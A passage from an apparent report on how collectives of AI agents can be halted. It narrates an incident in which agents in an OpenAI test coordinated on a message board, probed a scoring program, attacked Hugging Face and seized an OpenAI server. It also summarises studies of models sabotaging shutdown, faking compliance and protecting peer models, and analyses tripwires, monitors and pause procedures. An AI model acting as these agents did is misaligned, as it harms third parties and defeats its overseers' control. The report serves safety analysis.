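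The agent that proposed one of these experiments did not go through with it when its own turn came. It had suggested that agents about to finish leave behind a small program to report how the scorer worked, and several did so at some risk to their own results. It prepared a more ambitious version for itself but deleted it minutes before submitting, having decided that the group would learn too little to justify the risk to its score. This is close to self-exemption, although the reasoning may have been sound, since other agents had already supplied most of the evidence. An overseer would find it hard to tell whether an agent that gave such a reason was just making an excuse.

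These cases complicate the theory of shutdown incentives, which mostly concerns whether an agent will resist its own shutdown. Here, agents accepted the end of their own runs because other agents would carry on their goal. Making each agent indifferent to its own shutdown would not have stopped this collective, and might even have made more agents willing to end their runs for it.

### Who stopped the attack

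The agents never decided to stop. People and accidents ended the attack in stages, as described in OpenAI's August technical report and the findings of Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using an earlier message board. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
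| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the affected service offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing. Agents start a new board on 8 July. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same moment, including all eleven leading coordinators of the attack. The cause is unknown. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems. |
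| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face attack and blocks the test completely. |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the model family. It finds one more version on 29 July. |

The largest single reduction in the attack, on 12 July, may have been an accident. The investigators think an outside process probably killed the agents, because they saw so many stop at once and saw none discuss a shared deadline. They report no evidence that the agents chose to leave.

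Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how its staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. But the company could not identify the model behind the attack and had no means of halting the agents. They kept running on OpenAI's computers for six more days, and some of them turned to OpenAI's own systems.

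The locked-out agents did not take the loss of access as a sign that somebody wanted them to stop either. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another considered creating new credentials, then also decided to wait. A third told the board that its route was dead.

OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, so most of the delay came from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. The advice of 27 June came 22 days before anyone stopped the July runs. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. In that time, agents gained full control of one of the company's servers and created a new administrator account. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes.

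### Protecting another model from shutdown

The Hugging Face agents were willing to let each other's runs end for the sake of the group. Experiments with other models have found almost the reverse. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown without being asked. The tests covered GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

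Each model had a task from a user and some information about its past dealings with another model, its "peer". The researchers tested whether it would follow the user's instructions or act to protect the peer. All eight models sometimes protected the peer by putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling a shutdown process, pretending to comply when they expected someone to be watching, or trying to copy the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

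Models protected peers more when those peers had a reputation for cooperating, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. The highest rate the study found, for cooperative peers, was 99%, which is a poor guide to how often a typical model would do this. The models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. This is worrying for collectives, because an agent tested alone may look more willing to stop than it would be among other agents.

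The experiments show only what models did, and solidarity is one of several motives that would produce the same behaviour. A model may treat deleting another system as a harm to avoid, much as it would avoid deleting a user's files. It may also be imitating the many stories in which machines rescue each other. These two explanations fit the protection of uncooperative peers better than loyalty does, while the stronger protection of cooperative peers looks more like a returned favour. The motive matters in practice because a model trying to prevent permanent loss might accept a temporary halt if it knew that the peer would resume later. That reassurance would have less effect on a model that sides with its peers against the user.

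Whatever their motive, agents that protect their peers would distort a vote on halting. They would tend to vote against stopping a faulty member, and some might give false evidence to protect it. But agents do not always protect their peers. In the Hugging Face incident, there was pressure to sacrifice runs, and the collective readily gave up members when the group's goal seemed to require it. Whether agents protect or give up a peer may therefore depend on what they are trying to achieve.

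### Resisting a halt and obeying the wrong one

Self-exemption in the strict sense requires the agent to know about the halt. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, tested single models under this condition. Each model worked on a simple task and learned that its computer would shut down before it could finish. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when instructed not to interfere with it. In the worst case, a model did so 97% of the time. The rates varied widely with the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they told the model to allow the shutdown and how strongly they suggested that its survival was at stake.

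An agent can also stop too readily. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to provoke failures in working AI agents, describes an agent that mistook an impostor for its owner and shut itself down at the impostor's request. Such an agent would score perfectly on a test of whether agents resist shutdown. Its willingness to stop is a weakness because anyone who can pass for the owner can take over the authority to stop it.

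The agents on the message board ran into the same difficulty. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check who had sent a "HOLD" or "GO". Wijk and colleagues counted 19 agents with keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature could prove only which agent had sent a message, since no agent on the board had been given the right to command the others.

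The Hugging Face agents are weaker evidence of self-exemption than they first appear. They found reasons to exceed the limits of their task, but nobody ordered them to halt before the runs ended or made them responsible for halting each other. They might have behaved better with a clear duty to stop and a way to reach a human. The shutdown experiments suggest that a clear order would help but would not be enough, because some models sabotaged a shutdown they had been explicitly told to allow.

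## Automatic tripwires set from outside

A tripwire halts a collective without needing the agents' agreement. People set its limit in advance, so nobody has to decide while the danger is growing. This helps because people often fail to use a stop even when the rules require it. Perez gives the example of airline pilots, who must break off a landing if the approach becomes unstable but do so in only about 3% of such cases.

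### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire has five parts: a measured quantity, a limit, an automatic action, a safe state in which the system can wait, and a reset that lets it start again. The table shows these parts for a chemical plant, the US stock market and an imagined collective that pays invoices.

| Part | Chemical plant | US stock market | Collective that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
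| Measured quantity | Pressure in a vessel | S&P 500 share index | Payments per minute |
| Limit | Maximum safe pressure | 7% below the previous day's close | 300 |
| Automatic action | Close the feed valve | Stop trading in all shares | Block new payments |
| Safe state | Vessel sealed off and cooling | No trades, but traders can cancel orders | Unsent payments on hold, records intact |
| Reset | Operators inspect, then restart | Auctions begin after 15 minutes | A person finds the cause, then restarts |

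For economies in which many agents trade, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes measuring how fast transactions between agents are increasing, whether one group is taking over a resource, and how quickly agents are creating new tools. A small breach of a limit would make transactions more expensive or slow down the busiest agents, while a large one would pause all non-essential activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds another warning sign: many agents switching between marketplaces at the same time.

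Defining a safe state takes the most thought when agents control equipment. Perez notes that machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez complains that such rules rarely specify what counts as one. Even a collective that only makes payments needs a defined safe state, because a halt can interrupt a transfer. If the designers decide beforehand whether to complete or reverse interrupted transfers, no agent can cite an unfinished one as a reason to exempt itself from the halt.

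### Designing for a lost signal

Chemical plants and refineries have safety systems separate from the controls that run the plant day to day. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack*, these systems act only when the plant becomes unsafe, and then either bring it back to safe levels or shut it down.

The designers of an automatic safety system have to assume that the system itself will sometimes break. On a fuel line, for example, a spring can push a valve shut while compressed air holds it open for as long as the safety controller sends a current. If the pressure gets too high, the controller cuts the current and the valve closes. The valve also closes if a wire breaks, the controller fails or the air supply leaks. Engineers call this design fail-safe, because the plant can run only while the signal keeps arriving. By contrast, a broken wire usually leaves an alarm bell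 silent, as if nothing were wrong.

A collective could have the same protection if its agents needed permissions that expired every ten seconds. A monitor would renew them only while its readings were up to date and within the limits. Under this rule, the agents in the stress test by Zhan and colleagues would have stopped because the logs arrived late.

The drawback of an automatic tripwire is a false halt whenever the monitor or the network fails. Industrial plants reduce this problem by using several sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a danger and a 1% chance of a false alarm. With two sensors, either of which can stop the plant, the chance of a miss falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a false halt rises to about 2%. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, both chances are about 0.03%. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but three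 monitors that read from the same database would all fail if it became overloaded.

Stopping is also not always safe when a signal is lost. If agents control the pumps that cool a reactor, the pumps should keep running when the agents stop.

### How US stock markets halt and reopen

Stock exchanges have the fullest public record of automatic halts, which they call circuit breakers. In the United States, a computer checks the S&P 500 every second against the previous day's close. If the index falls 7%, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

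The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) examines the four halts of March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 drove prices down.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halting mechanism worked each time, stopping trading in more than 9,000 shares, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The working group also found that prices became steadier afterwards and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. That conclusion is less secure, because nobody knows what prices would have done without a halt. The group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with trading firms as advisers, so it was partly judging its own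 work.

Halting by hand was slower than halting automatically at CME, which trades futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) and had no direct feed of the halt messages. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late, after some 4,400 contracts had been traded. The automatic halts also failed to stop about 5,000 options trades, which the options exchanges later cancelled. A collective whose agents send emails or delete files could not cancel those actions afterwards.

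US halts end on a timetable. After the 15 minutes, each exchange gathers the waiting orders and holds an auction to find a price at which trading can resume. Since October 2020, share-index futures have resumed five minutes before shares, so that their prices can guide those auctions. A timed reopening suits a market because the halt is meant to give people time to take in the news. It would be a poor rule for a collective working from a faulty instruction, since the instruction would still be faulty 15 minutes later. *Distributional AGI Safety* would therefore let agents resume fully only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

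### Limits that were too low, then too high

The exchanges took decades to arrive at these limits. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, they agreed to halt trading when it dropped by 250 points and again at 400, then about 12% and 19% of its value. As share prices rose, those point limits came to represent smaller percentage falls. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but not by enough. That October, a fall of 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again when trading resumed, and the second limit closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, later pointed out that the Dow had fallen as far as the first limit on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign of trouble that would have justified a halt.

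The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the limits at 10%, 20% and 30%, which led to the opposite error, a failure to halt trading when it was needed. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, and some shares traded for as little as one cent. The circuit breaker did not trigger because the fall never reached 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, since the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. The exchanges adopted the present limits only after this crash.

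Large stock market falls are rare, so learning where to set a limit takes a long time. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962. Designers of a tripwire for AI agents have far less history to learn from, and each new generation of models may behave differently from the one they tested.

### Whether a limit makes people rush

A known limit might itself cause a halt. Traders who fear the market is about to close with their shares unsold may sell at once and push the price down to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

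China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The circuit breaker closed the market on its first day. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that on Thursday the index reached the 5% limit at 9:42. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within two minutes the index had reached the 7% limit. The regulator suspended the rule that night and blamed a magnet effect.

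The regulator also said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump, and investors had other reasons to sell, since the currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. But the breaker's design probably made the slump worse. Analysts quoted in *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout* said the limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points locked traders in until the next day. In the United States, the gap between the first halt and closure for the day is 13 points.

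The wider evidence on circuit breakers is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared model markets with and without a breaker. With one, prices swung more sharply near the limit, which made them more likely to hit it. The data they examined agreed with the model. The breaker could leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares with their own daily price ceilings. By one measure, the pull towards those ceilings grew six-fold as the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker, though the result rests on a small group of shares.

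By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the US halts of March 2020. The working group noted that the index fell 6.1% on 11 March but did not continue to 7%, and that it never reached 13% on the four halt days. Both bodies represent exchanges, which run the breakers. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), which has no such connection, also found calmer trading near a limit, but it studied limits on single shares, which do not close the whole market.

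These findings can all be true if the rush depends on what people stand to lose by waiting. A 15-minute pause costs a trader little, while closure for the day can be expensive. The trigger for the halt may matter too. A theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, found that the pull is weaker when the halt depends on how much prices are swinging rather than how far they have fallen.

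AI agents might also rush to finish a task if they can see that a halt is near. In the shutdown experiments, some models changed their behaviour when they learned that a halt was coming. Short pauses, well-spaced limits and a promise that work will resume would reduce the incentive to hurry.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A limit should reflect what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a false halt and L the loss from a missed one. Carrying on costs p × L on average, and halting costs (1 − p) × C. Halting is cheaper when

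p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

If a false halt wastes $10,000 of work and a missed halt loses $990,000, the collective should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. The $990,000 counts only the loss that a halt would still prevent. If most of the damage is already done, that figure is smaller and the case for halting is weaker.

The rule is easy to state, but a good monitor can struggle to meet even a 1% threshold when danger is rare. Imagine 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, running day and night. Suppose that danger arises in 1 of every 100,000 agent-hours. A monitor detects 95% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours when nothing is wrong. Then

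- agent-hours per day = 1,200 × 24 = 28,800
- real dangers detected per day = 28,800 × 0.00001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27
- false alarms per day = 28,800 × 0.001 ≈ 29
- share of alarms that are real = 0.27 / (0.27 + 29) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99 in 100 alarms are false, even though the monitor is wrong only once in a thousand quiet hours. By the rule above, halting at every alarm makes sense only if missing a danger does at least 105 times as much harm as a false halt. Missing a serious attack could well do that much harm. But false alarms would come about every 50 minutes, and if each one stopped the whole collective for 15 minutes, the agents would be idle nearly a quarter of the time.

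Requiring a second monitor to confirm each alarm helps less if the two monitors tend to make the same errors. False alarms would fall to about one a month if the errors were independent, but there would still be about 11 a day if the errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found between language models. Only 2% of the confirmed alarms would then be real.

Making false halts less disruptive is more promising. Pausing only the agent that triggered the alarm, for the same 15 minutes, would lose about 7 of 28,800 agent-hours a day. That loss is small enough to justify acting on weak evidence. The narrow halt fails if other agents have already acted on the faulty agent's output, so a tripwire also needs a wider halt for stronger evidence, as in the graded schemes proposed for agent economies.

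### What AI monitors detect today

Price and pressure are easy to measure, but many of the dangers in a collective can't be measured directly, so developers use software to read what agents do and judge whether it is harmful. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) addresses harm that builds up from steps that each look safe, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary to an outsider. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses earlier runs to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and it can intervene when that probability is too high.

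In tests, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model judging each step by itself caught 52.6% and raised false alarms in 38.2%. With only 72 test runs, the monitor's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%. The comparison also favours the monitor, because the tests defined violations using largely the same rules it relies on. More than half of the test runs contained a violation. If only 1 run in 1,000 did, fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms would be real, even at the published rates.

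Anthropic's figures come from a setting closer to real use. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company built 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on each one ten times. Axios reported that the monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and 20 in none. By August 2026, the company was filtering its monitors' alerts down to about 50 cases a week for researchers to read, a manageable number, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But a tripwire connected to a monitor that never detects half of the attacks would miss them too, however quickly it acted on the rest.

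### Who controls the tripwire

When a tripwire triggers the halt automatically, authority over the halt passes to the people who set its limit, maintain its sensor or are allowed to switch it off. These people can be much less visible than a manager with a stop button.

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 and killed eleven people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the crew had bypassed several of the rig's protections. The chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, said it was standard practice to set some gas detectors to "inhibited", so that they reported gas to a control panel without sounding an alarm. This was meant to keep false alarms from waking the crew. The crew had also bypassed a system that cut electrical power if the ventilation safeguards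 failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran that way.

Accounts differ on how much of the alarm system was off that night. Williams told investigators that it had been inhibited for a year and that he had complained repeatedly, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). He was suing Transocean, the rig's owner, at the time. In response, Transocean cited statements from crew members who had heard alarms and an inspection that April that had found no detectors inhibited, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

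An undisputed design decision may have mattered more. The detectors at the engine rooms' air intakes could sound an alarm on the bridge but could not stop the engines. The bridge crew had to do that, but they had no training or procedure for it. Several alarms sounded, but nobody shut the engines down. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. In effect, the rig had sensors and limits but nothing that acted on them automatically, so it still depended on people to decide within minutes.

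An outsider can also try to take over a tripwire. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia. E&E News says these controllers were built to stop the plant without waiting for a human if enough of them detected a problem. The hackers' software, later named Triton, could rewrite the controllers' instructions. It might have let them disable the safety system and then cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Before they could do so, the controllers they had targeted shut down part of the plant. Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports that the safety system detected the malicious code within minutes and stopped the refinery.

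After the first shutdown, in June, specialists from the manufacturer tested the controller, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. The hackers remained in the system until a second shutdown in August led to a proper investigation. A tripwire that goes off for no visible reason may be broken, or someone may have tampered with it, so a reset rule should require an explanation before work resumes.

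Petro Rabigh also had a simple defence that its staff used inconsistently. Some controllers accepted new instructions only after a person had turned a physical key, but staff left others permanently in the mode that allowed changes, and the hackers could alter only those. The limits on an agent collective could have the same protection, so that no message from an agent, or from someone with a stolen password, would be enough to change them.

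US exchanges have gone further in controlling who may alter a halt. Their limits are public, and the exchanges need the SEC's approval to change them. Rules filed with the SEC in 2022 require exchanges to take part in every industry-wide test of the circuit breakers and to jointly send the SEC an analysis of every halt. Trading firms, which know the market best but also have money at stake, still advise on the limits.

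By contrast, Perez finds that AI companies mostly judge for themselves what evidence should lead to a halt. A company that can raise its own limit when a deadline approaches can exempt itself as freely as a manager who controls a halt button, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Some bypasses are necessary, for example while engineers replace a sensor. If a bypass ended automatically after a day unless someone outside the team renewed it, it could not last for five years unnoticed.

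### Speed, and what nobody measured

Tripwires do best on delay. In the earlier example of the wrong payments, a tripwire would remove the 30 minutes that managers spent deciding and leave 12 for detection and execution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. If every payment were held for 12 minutes before it left the account, the halt would come in time to stop nearly all the wrong ones, but correct payments would also be 12 minutes late.

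Tripwires do worst on dangers nobody thought to measure. A limit on payments per minute would not catch a single large payment to a fraudster. Designers can partly make up for this by setting limits on broad quantities, such as total spending, the number of agents running or the amount of data leaving the system. An unforeseen danger that grows large enough may still push one of these over its limit.

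In the Hugging Face incident, the right quantity to monitor would simply have been the number of messages between agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, so it could have set the limit at zero. The first post on the new board on 8 July would then have stopped the run more than two days before the attack. But someone would have had to suspect that the agents could find a channel and put a sensor on it. The sensor would also have needed records that the agents could not alter, since they were already looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

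OpenAI has since built a monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The company told Axios that this monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI built the monitor knowing what those agents had done, so a very different incident will be a better test.

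## Operators and companies with the power to stop their own agents

A monitor like OpenAI's alerts people, and whether the agents stop depends on what those people do. The staff who run a collective and the company that employs them are the obvious choice to hold the authority to stop it, because they have the passwords, know what the agents are supposed to be doing, and can act without asking a court or a regulator. But people who have a working way to stop a system often fail to use it.

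In February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped on an escalator near Boston. According to Perez, two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Some riders may not have known they were allowed to press the stop button. After the man died, the transit authority told the public that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. In a second accident there in July, the rider just ahead pressed the button, WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports.

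Washington's transit authority kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator that no one stopped in time.

Airline pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they know the rules require it. A likely reason is that most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so a pilot who carries on usually sees nothing go wrong. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

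Staff can also explain away an alarm. In November 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, indicated high pressure in the equipment. The operators blamed a familiar problem with liquid collecting in a vent pipe, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement on 27 June 2026. They traced suspicious activity to agents moving through the company's network but let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI says the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July.

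### Who may stop a plant or a train

Industrial safety rules have long had to address the gap between seeing a danger and having the authority to act on it. In US chemical plants, federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", because a badly executed shutdown can itself release hazardous chemicals. Other workers have a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal doesn't shut down the plant.

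California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Since October 2017, refineries in the state have had to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The operator can reject an employee's recommendation. This arrangement allows the order to come from someone who works with the equipment rather than from a manager responsible for output.

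Early railways gave many more people the power to raise an alarm. Perez describes the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry detonators, small explosive charges to clip to the rail to warn an approaching train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, whether or not the danger seemed real, and then proceed with caution. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. This worked much like a default pause, a rule that activity stops unless a person confirms in time that the alarm is false.

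Train passengers have a more limited power. On current British carriages, pulling the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This restriction also limits the harm from misuse. One British operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

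An alarm that does not stop a train can make people panic if nobody answers it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out by themselves.

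A company could divide authority over an agent collective in the same way, by how much harm a mistaken halt would do. It might let any employee pause one agent's payments but let only a trained operator stop agents that control machinery. Anyone who raises an alarm should also get an answer, so that a warning like the one in late May reaches someone who can act on it.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

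How often companies stop their own systems in practice is harder to establish. The best evidence is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database.

Perez took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then classified the other 1,400, each without seeing the other's answers. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements under a fixed procedure and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

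In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off that acted in real time | 32 |

Private organisations stopped systems more often than regulators or courts did, but decisions to stop a system were rare, with 76 in 1,213 incidents, or about 6%. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages, and Uber suspended its tests of driverless cars in 2018 after one killed a pedestrian. Both companies acted after the harm was already public.

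All 972 unstopped cases could in principle have been stopped. In 340 of them, somebody had a stop available but did not use it. Across all 1,213 incidents, people had a stop available in 580 and used it in 238 of those, or 41%. The true rate is probably higher, because a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to be reported to a database of harms.

A stop was possible in the other 632 unstopped cases. Perez sorted these by whether the obstacle was legal (nobody had the authority to use or require a stop) or technical (nobody had built one).

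| Type of harm or system | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All harms | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Agents only (already counted above) | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row matters most for companies that run agents, since they seldom need new legal authority to stop their own systems. The row suggests that they often lack the technical means to do so. However, of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. Six cases are far too few to support much of a conclusion about collectives of software agents.

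Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. The share stopped was 18% for systems that were not agents, 23% for those that assisted a human decision, and 32% for agents. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. The models also agreed on some wrong answers. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. That error rate does not apply to the easier cases, but the shared errors fit Kohli's finding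 that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread on online platforms. Perez counted these as legal gaps, even though no technology can reliably screen them out in advance. Giving that limitation more weight would move many of these cases into the technical category. The finding that most systems were never stopped is more secure, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share from 80% to 86%.

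### OpenAI's default pause

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed what its staff must do when an alarm goes off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out the procedure:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and written reasoning.
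2. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
3. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The important change is that staff must now ask whether the alarm is false, rather than whether the test needs to stop, as they did on 27 June. They had already confirmed that agents were moving through the network, so the alarm was not false. Under the new procedure, they would have had to pause the test if the alert was classed as severe enough.

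The new deadline would also have helped on 19 July. If the first alert had triggered the new procedure immediately, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, about five hours before they began to stop them.

Even so, the procedure can be too slow for a collective that does damage quickly. In the earlier example of the wrong payments, if the alert took 30 minutes, the decision another 30 and the execution 2, the agents would send 12,400 wrong payments instead of 8,400. If the number of faulty agents also doubled every 10 minutes, the total would be about 209,000. The deadline mainly prevents a decision from taking hours.

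The pause also still depends on people, so the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says it is working on a way to terminate tests automatically when staff do not respond within a short time. Inaction would then lead to a halt, as it did for the train driver who heard no further signal. In the long term, the company aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A tripwire would then replace the responders' decision, and false halts would remain a problem.

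Until then, the procedure's weakest point is deciding that an alarm is false. The operators at La Porte would probably have said they knew what was causing theirs. Frequent false alarms make people more likely to dismiss a real one. The imagined monitor in the tripwire example raised about 29 false alarms a day, and spending half an hour on each would take more than 14 hours. OpenAI reduces the workload by paging staff only for the most severe alerts, but this leaves weaker signs, such as the first message on a new board, to ordinary judgement.

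The monitor may also miss an agent that hides its intentions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic scientists, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The system also checks internal activity and actions, not just written reasoning.

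When OpenAI announced the procedure, it required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it required monitoring for all tool use. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models, so extending it to every agent would be expensive.

After a serious incident, OpenAI, which has some of the world's most capable agents, was still working out basic parts of the authority to stop them. In August it promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart. It is also building tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once.

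### What the safety frameworks cover

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Perez finds that none of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model already in operation, though they would be a natural place to say who may stop a running collective. They mainly govern whether the company develops or releases a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Google DeepMind's current framework dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025. The table combines the terms of these three policies with Perez's analysis.

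| Company | What it undertakes to hold back | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Development and release, as needed, in two of three scenarios about competitors | It does not bind itself to its recommendations for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Release, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | It assesses the remaining risk itself |
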